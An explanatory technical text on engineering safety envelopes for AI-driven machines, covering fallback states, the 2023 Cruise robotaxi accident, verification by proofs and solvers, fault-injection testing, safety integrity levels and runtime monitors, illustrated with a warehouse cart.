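Taken literally, this rule can also stop a machine permanently. Suppose the cart approaches a blind corner where someone might step out and walk towards it at 1.6 m/s. With a delay of 0.2 s, the cart may travel at 1 m/s when it is 1.57 m from the corner, but its permitted speed falls to zero at 0.32 m, so it never gets round. The site could install a mirror or a fixed sensor that covers the far side, or the cart could swing wide to see round the corner earlier. Otherwise, the engineer has to accept possible contact at a speed low enough to meet the force limits.

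### Machines that cannot simply stop

So far, the response to any doubt has been to brake. Standing still with the brakes on is the cart's fallback condition, the state a machine is brought to when normal operation can no longer be justified. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping an action midway can create risks of its own. The cart shouldn't stop halfway across a forklift lane, and a robot arm shouldn't stop while holding a hot casting above someone's head. Gill-Lakhowal recommends approving a way to exit each action in advance, and testing it by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments.

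Some machines have no safe way to stop at all in the middle of their work:

- **An aeroplane** needs airspeed to stay up. The F-16 system that Hobbs and colleagues describe falls back to a climb. For a longer failure, an unmanned aircraft might circle and then land, but circling lasts only as long as the fuel.
- **An exothermic reactor** makes its own heat, so switching off the heater isn't enough. Suppose a vessel at 160 °C loses its cooling and starts to warm by 3 °C a minute. At a constant rate it would take 13 minutes to reach 200 °C. If the reaction speeds up twofold with every 10 °C, it takes about four and a half. The fallback is to close the feed, keep the cooling water running and perhaps inject a chemical that stops the reaction. Designers therefore choose a feed valve that springs shut when power fails and a cooling valve that springs open.
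- **A walking robot** balances by constantly moving its joints, and may fall if someone cuts the power. The top of a rigid pole 1.7 m tall hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A robot whose knees buckle would probably land more slowly, but nobody should be standing next to it.

A fallback has to work despite the fault that triggered it. A walking robot can crouch or sit before the power goes off, if it has enough energy and working joints left. A drone that has lost its position can't hover over a fixed point, but it may still be able to level itself and descend.

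Such robots have no published international safety standard yet. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories. To fill the gap, ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots, on legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 it was a committee draft, open for comment by national bodies. DIN, the German standards body, began a project to adopt it in March 2026.

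The draft still has to pass further votes, and a second part, on integrating the robots into workplaces, will follow. Neither part will cover humanoids in homes, because the standard applies only where the public has restricted access or none. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. BSI notes that companies are already using self-balancing robots at their sites, so for now each manufacturer has to justify its own fallback.

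### Falling back in stages

Some faults allow a less drastic response called staged degradation, in which a machine slows down or drops tasks step by step as it loses abilities. If the cart lost one of its two scanners, it could continue at half speed, and if it lost both, it would stop.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained. The commissioned report that Cruise (2024) released after a serious accident reproduces the scheme:

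| Degraded state | What has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something minor | Finish the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Enough to put driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering out of places such as junctions |
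| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The responses become cruder as the faults get worse. Pulling over leaves the car in a better place than stopping in its lane, but it requires working sensors and software. If the software overestimates the car's abilities or misjudges its situation, the car may attempt a manoeuvre that makes matters worse.

### The Cruise accident

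On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds for the commissioned report:

| Time from the car's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The car's software commands braking and steering |
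| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The pedestrian was under the car throughout the second movement, which reached 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

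The software chose its response based on the type of object, the place of impact and the likely severity. It determined the place of impact from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was lying low, and just before contact the laser scanners used for this check detected only her raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a move to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

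The car was already in the outermost lane, but a second error, a wrongly labelled lane edge in its map, kept the software from accepting the spot as a place to stop. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the ordinary sense. The car carried out its fallback as designed, but based on wrong information about what had happened. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

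A check designed for something else ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned faster than the others, and the software treated this as a loss of driving ability. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Robotaxi companies call the state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term overstates how safe the state is, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone underneath. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their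 confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Exponent likewise accepts that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 vehicles and described a software update that would have kept the car stationary. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the U.S. road safety regulator, closed the investigation after Cruise had ceased operations. Correcting the detection of impacts addresses the error in this accident, but the software may misread the next one differently. A rule to stay still after any contact with a possible person would also cover mistakes nobody has foreseen, though stopped cars would sometimes block lanes. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis had pushed the design away from staying still.

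Cruise paid for the main report and blacked out parts of the technical analysis, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the report shows the company in the best possible light. Cruise also admitted giving NHTSA a false record of the crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The timings above are probably not skewed in Cruise's favor, though, because they come largely from the car's own data and are damaging to the company.

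### When the machine may move again

The accident shows why restarting needs its own rules. A sensible rule is to let a machine restart by itself only if its sensors covered everything relevant while it stood still. If the cart stops for a person and its scanner tracks them until they have left, it can safely move off by itself. But if the scanner stopped working for even two seconds, somebody may have knelt down beside the cart to see what was wrong.

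After a blind stop, the cart shouldn't start moving again just because the signal has returned. The cause of the stop has to be gone, and a fresh check has to show that the area is clear, including places the sensors can't cover. A person has to check those places, which is why engineers put the reset button where its user can see the danger area, but out of reach of anyone inside it. Pressing reset should only permit movement, and starting the cart should require a separate command.

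Old commands are also a hazard. If the network fails for ten seconds, the planner's messages may queue up and then arrive all at once. The enforcer should check the age of commands as well as readings, discard old ones, and have the planner replan from the current state.

### When limits conflict

Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. Suppose the cart carries a tall load that may topple if it brakes harder than 1 m/s². After a gap in the data, the cart is 0.5 m from the loading dock's edge and moving at 1.2 m/s. To stop in time, it has to brake at 1.2²/(2 × 0.5) = 1.44 m/s². The quadratic program in its filter therefore has no solution and returns no command.

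The usual remedy is to relax the less important limit by an amount δ, called a slack variable, and to charge heavily for it:

minimise (u − u_plan)² + pδ² subject to u ≤ −1.44, u ≥ −1 − δ and δ ≥ 0

Here u is the acceleration and p is a large weight. The edge remains a hard limit, so the program brakes at 1.44 m/s². This exceeds the load's limit by 0.44 m/s², the smallest excess that still respects the edge limit.

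Relaxing both limits equally would be a mistake. The program would brake at about 1.22 m/s², a compromise between the two limits, and the cart would need 0.59 m to stop. It would go 9 cm over the edge and might also lose its load. Penalizing a breach of the edge limit 100 times as heavily cuts the overshoot to less than 2 mm, but the right weight varies by situation, as it did for penalties in training.

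Ranking the limits strictly avoids the weights. The filter first finds the smallest possible breach of the top limit, which is normally zero. It holds that result fixed, finds the smallest possible breach of the second limit, and continues down the list. It then chooses, from the commands that remain, the one nearest to the planner's. This takes several calculations per cycle, and the filter still needs a default, such as full braking, in case they don't finish in time.

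Even the top limit may be impossible to keep. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s, the cart will go over the edge whatever it does. It should still brake fully, because it will then cross more slowly. A smaller breach can also do more harm than a larger one, since one centimetre into a person's leg matters more than ten centimetres into a painted zone. The ranking therefore has to reflect injuries, using distances or forces only to measure them.

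The manufacturer sets the ranking, as it does the limits, and the planner should not be able to change it. It is easy to agree that people come before the machine, and the machine before the schedule. Ranking is harder when every option could hurt someone. The cart should sacrifice its load to avoid the edge only if nobody is standing where the load would fall, and a bus that brakes hard to save a pedestrian may injure a passenger. An engineer can make the ranking depend on who is nearby, but then it also depends on the sensors detecting people correctly.

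## How is an envelope verified before the machine runs?

A cart with a filter, a map of zones and a fallback is still only a design. Before it works above a loading dock, its manufacturer has to show four things:

| Claim | For the cart | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are the right ones | Staying behind the line at no more than 2 m/s prevents the injuries on the hazard list | Hazard reviews, measurements on site |
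| The enforcer keeps the limits in a model of the machine | Braking at the switching distance keeps d ≥ 0 | Theorem provers, solvers |
| The code implements the enforcer | The program computes that distance correctly for every input | Code analysis, tests |
| The hardware runs the code in time | The brakes engage within the assumed delay, every time | Timing analysis, trials with the real computer |

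Hobbs and colleagues distinguish validation ("Did we build the right system?") from verification ("Did we build the system right?"). Checking the envelope's limits is validation, and the rest of the checking is verification.

### Checking the limits

An assessor traces each limit back to the injury it should prevent and repeats the calculation behind it. Teams also do a hazard and operability study, in which they go through the design with guide words such as "more", "late" and "reverse". For example, a team applying "late" to the brake signal would ask how long the spring takes to close the brake.

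Some figures in the envelope have to be measured. Suppose a team makes 20 trial stops from 2 m/s. The stopping distances average 0.93 m with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, and none exceeds the 1.0 m that the envelope assumes. These trials are still not enough to claim with 95% confidence that 99% of stops will stay below 1.0 m. If the distances are normally distributed, 20 measurements support that claim only for a limit 3.3 standard deviations above the average, which is 1.03 m. A brake at a loading dock would also need a higher target than 99%, which allows 1 stop in 100 to exceed the limit.

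*Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, recommends repeating the final on-site test of a stopping function enough times for this kind of analysis.

### Proving the switch without knowing the planner

Slagel and colleagues at NASA derived the width of the drone's warning ring from a proof that belongs to a more general scheme. They model the machine as a hybrid program, which combines sudden steps, such as a change of controller, with continuous motion. Their tool, Plaidypvs, lets people reason about such programs inside PVS, a theorem prover in which a person guides the proof and the software checks every step. Unlike comparable tools, Plaidypvs can handle a program with a component left undefined, which in this case is the planner.

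The scheme uses three conditions. S is the safety property, M is the condition under which the planner may stay in control, and G describes states from which the backup controller works. The monitor checks M at least every τ seconds. The whole system is safe if three statements hold:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. If the planner runs for up to τ seconds after a check that found M true, S stays true, and M or G is true at the end.
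3. From any state where G is true, the backup controller keeps S true for as long as it runs.

For the cart, S is d ≥ 0, G is d ≥ v²/4, and M is the rule that the line must be further away than the switching distance. Only the second statement involves the planner, and all it needs is that the cart can't accelerate by more than 1 m/s². Within τ seconds the cart then covers at most vτ + τ²/2 and reaches at most v + τ, so M has to reserve

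vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/4

The proof therefore holds for a neural network, a hand-written program or a random number generator. It fails if someone fits a stronger motor.

The same inequality shows how often the sensors must report. If the cart travels at 1 m/s and its sensors reach only 0.5 m ahead, it has to treat the edge of their range as the line. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 m gives τ ≈ 0.15 s, so the usual 0.2 s cycle is too slow.

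Slagel and colleagues derive a similar requirement for two drones that meet head-on in a street between tall buildings. The backup controller moves one drone sideways by the required separation D, with acceleration A, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. Meanwhile the gap closes at up to twice the maximum speed V, so the planner may stay in control only while the gap exceeds

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 25 m, A = 2 m/s² and V = 15 m/s, that distance is 25 + 30(τ + 5) metres. A sensor with a range of 200 m must therefore report at least every 0.83 s. A range of 170 m is too short at any reporting rate, because the manoeuvre alone needs 175 m.

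In another of their examples, a drone follows a second drone and brakes when the gap gets too small. While working on the proof, the team found that it holds only if τ ≤ (V_max − V_min)/A, where τ is the time between checks. For speeds between 5 and 15 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², that means a check at least every 5 s.

The switching rule printed for this example seems to contain an error, though. With a check every second, the gap can shrink by 10 m before the follower brakes and by another 25 m while it brakes, but the printed rule reserves only 24 m beyond the minimum separation. It also reserves less as checks become rarer, when it should reserve more. A proof covers only the formula that someone typed into the prover, and a programmer who copied the printed rule would build an enforcer that brakes 11 m too late.

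To let the planner regain control, the scheme adds a fourth statement, which requires M to be true wherever the backup controller hands back control. A separate rule covers whether the machine gets back to such a state, but it proves only that some run does, not that every run does.

### Searching for a counterexample to a barrier function

A filter built on a barrier function h needs a different proof. In every state with h ≥ 0, the machine must be within its limits, and some command the actuators can deliver must satisfy ḣ ≥ −γh. An engineer can give both requirements to a solver, which looks for a state that violates one of them.

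Suppose someone overestimates the cart's brakes and proposes h = d − v²/5. At full braking, ḣ = −v + 0.8v = −0.2v. The solver might return the state d = 0.8 m, v = 2 m/s. In that state h is zero and must not decrease, but even under full braking it decreases at 0.4 m/s. The counterexample is real, since the cart needs 1.0 m to stop and has only 0.8 m. The correct function, h = d − v²/4, has no counterexample.

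Satisfiability modulo theories solvers can divide the state space into boxes and bound h and ḣ over each one. The solver discards every box that can't contain a counterexample and splits the rest. If no boxes remain, the barrier function is correct for the model. Solvers that work to a numerical tolerance can report false counterexamples at states that only just satisfy the condition, but a sound solver won't accept an incorrect barrier function.

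The other common method, used for polynomials, is to rewrite the expression that must not be negative as a sum of squares, as in x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1. The resulting proof is easy to check, but an expression may still be non-negative when the method fails, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. The computation also grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables needs a 6 × 6 matrix, while one of degree 8 in twelve variables needs a 1,820 × 1,820 matrix.

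Engineers can also train a neural network to propose h. A solver looks for a counterexample, and the engineers add it to the training data and retrain the network, repeating the cycle until the solver finds none. Because the solver checks h itself, it doesn't matter how the network arrived at it. If the cycle never ends, the engineers have no safe set to use.

### Proofs about neural networks

An alternative is to verify the learned planner itself. Many neural networks are built from simple units that either pass a signal on or output zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out huge groups of patterns at once. A well-known test case, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks of this size that advise unmanned aircraft which way to turn. In 2017, researchers proved properties of individual networks, such as that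 a network never gives certain advice when another aircraft is far away.

Those proofs cover a single output. To prove that a machine stays safe, the verifier has to account for the loop in which the network's output moves the machine and the machine's new state becomes the network's next input. It starts from a set of states, calculates bounds on the network's output, uses those to bound the next states, and repeats the process from there.

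The bounds tend to loosen at each step. If the cart is between 1.9 and 2.1 m from the line, moving at 0.9 to 1.1 m/s, and its network outputs an acceleration between −0.3 and +0.3 m/s², then 0.2 s later the distance is between 1.67 and 1.93 m. The uncertainty has grown from 0.20 to 0.25 m in one cycle. After enough cycles the calculated range includes the line, even if no real cart would reach it. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds but takes more computing.

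The usual benchmarks for closed-loop proofs are small. They include pendulums, cars that follow one another and simple aircraft models. These benchmarks have up to about a dozen state variables, cover a few seconds of motion, and use networks of a few dozen to a few hundred units. Verifiers can check image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that tiny changes to one particular image don't change its classification. A planner that turns camera images into motor commands may have billions of weights.

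*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* finds that formal verification of large models faces severe specification problems, in addition to the problem of size. For example, a rule about pedestrians refers to people and distances, but the network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian.

The paper proposes proving properties of the tractable components and of the interfaces between them. For the cart, an interface contract could state that the perception software reports a distance that is accurate to within 0.1 m and at most 0.2 s old, or reports "unknown". The proof about the enforcer can then rely on the contract, and tests have to show that the perception software meets it. Language models may draft such contracts, as long as an independent tool checks them.

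### From the model to the code and the clock

A correct formula can still become a faulty program. The cart's microcontroller might work in whole millimetres, using 16-bit integers that go up to 32,767. At 1,000 mm/s, it should calculate the braking distance as 1,000²/4,000 = 250 mm. But the square of 1,000 is a million, which doesn't fit. On many processors the number wraps round to 16,960, and the program reserves only 4 mm for braking.

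Static analysis tools can find this kind of error by calculating the range of every variable without running the program. Engineers can also generate the code automatically from the proven model, prove properties of the code itself, or run the code and the model on the same inputs and compare the outputs, as NASA did for the Safeguard geofence. These methods are practical because an enforcer's code is short.

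Timing needs separate evidence. If the slowest of a million test runs took 12 ms, the worst case could still be longer, because some combination of interrupts and memory delays may never have occurred in testing. Timing analysis tools calculate how long the slowest path through the program could take on a particular processor. They work best on simple code with loops of fixed length, which is one reason to prefer a braking formula to an optimisation program that may need more steps on some runs than on others.

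### Tests that try to make it fail

Simulation can cover far more situations than a test track, including those too dangerous to stage. Testing random situations finds rare failures slowly, so testers also search for those failures deliberately. They score each simulated run, for example by the smallest distance between the cart and the line, and use an optimiser to vary the conditions and make the score worse.

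Suppose a cart's brakes are slightly worse than its monitor assumes, with an extra delay of 0.05 s and deceleration of 1.9 m/s² instead of 2. The cart passes a check at 1 m/s when it is just over 0.58 m from the line. If the planner holds its speed, the monitor brakes at the next check and the cart stops 7 cm short. If the planner accelerates fully during that cycle, the cart stops 8 cm past the line. A thousand runs with a well-behaved planner might never include full acceleration at that moment, but an optimiser that controls the planner's commands should find it quickly. A search that finds no failure is encouraging but proves nothing about the situations it didn't try.

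Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of faults to see whether the protection works:

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| The scanner repeats its last reading | The brakes engage before the reserved distance runs out |
| Every message arrives 0.3 s late | The enforcer rejects the messages as stale and stops the cart |
| One bit flips in the stored braking rate | A checksum reveals the change and the cart stops |
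| The enforcer's program halts | The separate watchdog applies the brakes |

A single flipped bit could change a deceleration of 2,000 mm/s² to 4,048, which would roughly halve the distance that the enforcer reserves for braking. TR 5469 notes that a simulator lets testers inject faults at many points, and in combinations they could never arrange on a real machine.

In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, the enforcer's real computer receives simulated sensor signals, and the simulator responds to the computer's brake commands. This exposes late responses and faulty drivers without risking a cart. TR 5469 suggests running the same scenarios with a model, then with the real software, then with the real hardware, and finally running a selection of them on the physical machine, so that each stage checks the one before.

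The simulator needs checking too, including whether it is accurate enough for the purpose. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, for example, stayed within its limit in simulation but violated it on real ground.

### What failure-free hours can show

If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). A rate high enough to make that chance only 5% satisfies λn = ln 20 ≈ 3. So after n hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

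3/n

To show that a machine meets commercial aviation's target of less than one failure in a billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine running continuously, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested. The hours also have to come from the same version of the software, in conditions like those the machine will meet.

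A separate enforcer can reduce the testing enormously. Suppose the planner attempts something dangerous less than once in 100,000 hours, and the enforcer fails on fewer than one in 10,000 such occasions. Together they cause less than one accident in a billion hours. Showing the first figure takes 300,000 hours, which 100 carts can complete in about four months, and showing the second takes 30,000 staged attempts. (With 95% confidence in each figure, the confidence in both together is only about 90%.)

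This multiplication is valid only if the enforcer is no more likely to fail when the planner does. An oil spill could both confuse the planner and lengthen the braking distance. If only 1% of the planner's dangerous attempts happen on oil, and the enforcer always fails there, the accident rate is 100 times the target. The team would miss this problem if they staged all their test attempts on a clean floor.

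### Integrity levels and performance levels

IEC 61508 grades the reliability of safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL 1 to 4), much as ISO 13849-1 does for machinery by performance level (PL a to PL e). For functions in frequent or continuous use, both limit the rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the function unable to protect anyone:

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | Average time between them, at worst |
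|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | a | 10,000 hours |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 100,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 330,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 1 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 10 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | – | 100 million hours |

At PL d, the default for a robot's protective stop, 1,000 carts that each run for 4,000 hours a year could have up to four dangerous failures a year in total. A failure can hurt someone only if a planner also steers the cart toward the edge before anyone notices the fault, so the enforcer has to test itself often.

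Engineers calculate these rates from the failure data of each component, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and the chance that one cause disables several parts. To reach PL d, designers often use two channels, so that no single fault disables the function. The calculation covers only random hardware failures, which excludes bugs like the 16-bit overflow because they occur every time the same input comes up. The standards control bugs by prescribing methods of design, review and testing that get stricter with the level, so a function can be certified to PL d without anyone measuring how often its code is wrong.

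For functions needed less than about once a year, such as many automatic trips in process plants, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability of failure on each demand. For SIL 2, that probability must be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A learned planner can invalidate this calculation by making demands more frequent. A reactor trip that fails once in 200 demands and is needed once in ten years fails to act about once in 2,000 years. If a new planner runs so close to the limit that the trip is needed ten times a year, the same trip could fail once in 20 years. This overstates the failure rate, because frequent use would reveal some faults earlier, but the old SIL calculation no longer applies.

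### Standards for conventional safety functions around AI

Three documents deal directly with a conventional safety function around an AI system. The most concrete is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which remains active. It mainly covers unmanned aircraft and lets designers use a planner that doesn't meet aviation's usual development standards, provided the enforcer does. The more dangerous a planner failure would be, the more rigorously designers must develop the input checks, monitor, switch and backup controller.

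ASTM also requires designers to determine the enforcer's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a backup controller can resolve it. If the cart's brakes can hold it on slopes up to 5% and its scanner detects the line only in mapped aisles, the coverage is mapped aisles with slopes up to 5%, and the designer must prevent use anywhere else. Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. ASTM advises against using an enforcer to make up for a badly designed planner. The integration of hardware and software is covered in other documents.

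TR 5469, published in January 2024, classifies AI but sets no binding requirements. It assigns levels by how the AI is used. Levels A and B cover AI used inside a safety function or in its development. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at Level D, separation prevents any effect. It also assigns classes by how well engineers can verify the AI. Class I can meet existing safety standards, Class II needs extra methods, and for Class III no adequate methods are known.

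At Level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class, and the AI may even keep learning during operation. At Level C, TR 5469 has no solution for Class III. A planner built on a large neural network is probably Class III, so it matters greatly whether it counts as Level C or Level D.

It can be unclear whether an AI system belongs in Level C or Level D of TR 5469. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a system that warns operators how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship is refuelling. They classify the AI as Level D because an independent shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. But the warnings are meant to let operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary, and TR 5469's example of Level C is AI that raises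 or lowers the demand on a safety system. A planner that keeps proposing actions that its filter has to block or correct also fits that example, because it raises the demand on the filter.

For Level D, it is best to design the enforcer as if the planner were always trying to break a limit. The rate of accidents then can't exceed the enforcer's rate of dangerous failures, however badly the planner behaves. This design calls for a higher SIL or PL, and for self-tests that stop the machine when they find a fault.

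The successor to TR 5469, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still in draft. According to DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements, which TR 5469 lacks, and will cover non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will give examples. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, according to BSI. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still found no finished standard on the subject. Until there is one, manufacturers have to justify the classification themselves. In the European Union, some learned safety components also need an outside assessment.

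### Hazards nobody listed

All of this work starts from a list of hazards, so it can miss a hazard that isn't on the list. Suppose someone leaves an empty crate near the edge of the loading dock, too low for the cart's scanner to detect. The cart pushes the crate along and stops at the line as proven, but the crate falls onto a person below. The theorem about d ≥ 0 is still true, the code is correct and the brakes engage on time. Even three billion hours of testing might not reveal the problem if the testers only count how often the cart crosses the line.

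No tool can prove that a hazard list is complete, even though a solver can prove that a barrier function has no counterexample. Teams can find more hazards by studying accidents with similar machines and by asking the people who load, clean and repair them. TR 5469 recommends physical trials partly because they reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. It is also worth reviewing each of a proof's assumptions with workers at the site. The cart's proof assumes that the front of the cart reaches the line first, and a dock worker might well have pointed out that the crates could get there sooner.

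## How is the envelope checked while the machine runs?

A proof's assumptions can be true when an engineer checks them and false a month later because the dock floor is wet, the brake pads have worn down, or a new planner stacks the crates higher. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the absurd example of renaming the file for a proven bouncing-ball model "car", which does not make any car safer. A proof covers a machine only while the machine behaves like the model, so its engineers need a way to notice when it no longer does.

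### Deriving the test from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive a runtime test from the proof. The test compares two successive measurements and passes if some run of the proven model could have led from the first to the second. A theorem prover turns this condition into plain arithmetic in advance, so the machine only has to insert its readings.

For the cart, with a commanded acceleration u and a 0.2 s cycle, the model predicts

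v_next = v + 0.2u and d_next = d − 0.2v − 0.02u

If the cart brakes fully from 1 m/s, its speed should fall to 0.6 m/s in one cycle. On a wet floor that halves the braking to 1 m/s², the speed falls only to 0.8 m/s. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s, measurement error explains at most 0.1 m/s of the 0.2 m/s difference, so the test fails.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

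| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command takes effect | The proof permits this command in this state |
| Model monitor | At the next reading | The cart moved as the model predicts |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command takes effect | The cart will still be in the safe set at the next check, even if it deviates from the model by up to a stated amount |

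Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank with a controller that ran every 2 s. At 4 s the controller requested too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command before it took effect. Between 12 and 14 s a disturbance added water that the model didn't account for. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the command was acceptable. The model monitor detected it at 14 s, and draining the tank kept the level below the maximum.

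The cart, however, might not stop in time. Suppose it is travelling at a constant 1 m/s on a wet floor, but its switching distance of 0.58 m is for a dry floor. It passes a check just over 0.58 m from the line, so the brakes don't come on until the next check, at 0.38 m. One cycle later, the model monitor correctly detects that the cart is slowing too gently, but its alarm can't help because the brakes are already fully on. The cart is then 0.20 m from the line and needs 0.32 m to stop, so it goes 0.12 m over the edge.

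*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a filter can always recover from a bad command, because it can discard the command before anything moves. It can recover from a deviation in the physics only if the fallback begins when the deviation does. The prediction monitor helps by reserving extra stopping distance in advance. If it allows for weak brakes during one cycle, it reserves 0.34 m instead of 0.25 m for a stop from 1 m/s. That is enough for a small puddle, but stopping on a dock that is wet all the way to the edge takes 0.5 m.

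The cart therefore has to test its brakes before it depends on them. It must briefly brake harder than 1 m/s², because gentler braking works equally well on wet and dry floors. If the test fails, the enforcer switches to the wet-floor figure, which raises the switching distance at 1 m/s from 0.58 to 0.94 m. A test 5 m from the dock leaves plenty of room but checks only the floor at that spot. A test at the dock has to start at least 0.5 m from the line, so it saves little compared with always assuming a wet floor there. Where the floor often gets wet, always assuming a wet floor is probably the better choice.

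A model monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is dangerous. Platzer's proof assumes a ball that loses no energy when it bounces. A real ball bounces back lower, so it fails the test at once, even though it stays below the height limit that the proof guarantees. Engineers can widen the tolerance to avoid this, but must then repeat the proof with the wider tolerance. No tolerance can protect a machine if it may deviate from the model without limit between two readings.

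Deriving the controller monitors was fully automatic in four case studies and took between 0.3 s for the water tank and 23 s for a ground robot. The resulting formulas had between 12 and 163 operators, few enough for a small processor. They assume exact numbers, so a second tool, VeriPhy, translates them into machine code and proves that the translation preserves safety. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) applied both tools to simulated robots with unverified control software. The guarantee required collision-free plans and a valid model, and tests on real robots remained future work.

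### Scoring the margin over time

Some rules concern a stretch of time instead of one step. Signal temporal logic adds time windows and measured quantities to the temporal logic used for the loading bay. The rule

□[0,1] (d ≥ 0.1)

requires the cart to stay at least 0.1 m from the line throughout the next second. A monitor can give the rule a score, called its robustness, which for "always" is the smallest margin in the window. A positive score is the room to spare, and a negative one is the size of the violation. For a cart 0.5 m from the line at 1 m/s, the scores are:

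| What the cart does next | Closest distance to the line | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes on a dry floor | 0.25 m | +0.15 m |
| Brakes on a wet floor | 0 m | −0.10 m |
| Holds its speed | 0.5 m past it | −0.60 m |

For "eventually", the score is the largest margin in the window. If the cart must slow to 0.3 m/s within half a second and slows to 0.2 m/s in that time, it scores 0.1 m/s. An engineer who combines the two rules has to decide how many metres count as much as 0.1 m/s, or the combined score means little.

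*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes monitors that use only past measurements from those that also forecast. For this rule, the first kind would raise an alarm only when the cart was already within 0.1 m of the line. A forecasting monitor can act earlier, but its score is only as accurate as the forecast. If the forecast may be wrong by 0.2 m, the monitor has to intervene whenever the score falls below 0.2 m. According to the survey, runtime monitors scale to complicated robots, including two-armed ones, but give weaker guarantees than proofs made in advance.

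### Checking every path the machine might take

Software can calculate bounds on all the paths that current conditions allow, rather than forecast a single path. Suppose the cart is between 0.48 and 0.52 m from the line, moving at 0.95 to 1.05 m/s. If its brakes deliver between 1.9 and 2 m/s², it stops within 0.29 m, so the plan passes. If they might deliver only 1 m/s², the cart could need 0.55 m, so the plan fails.

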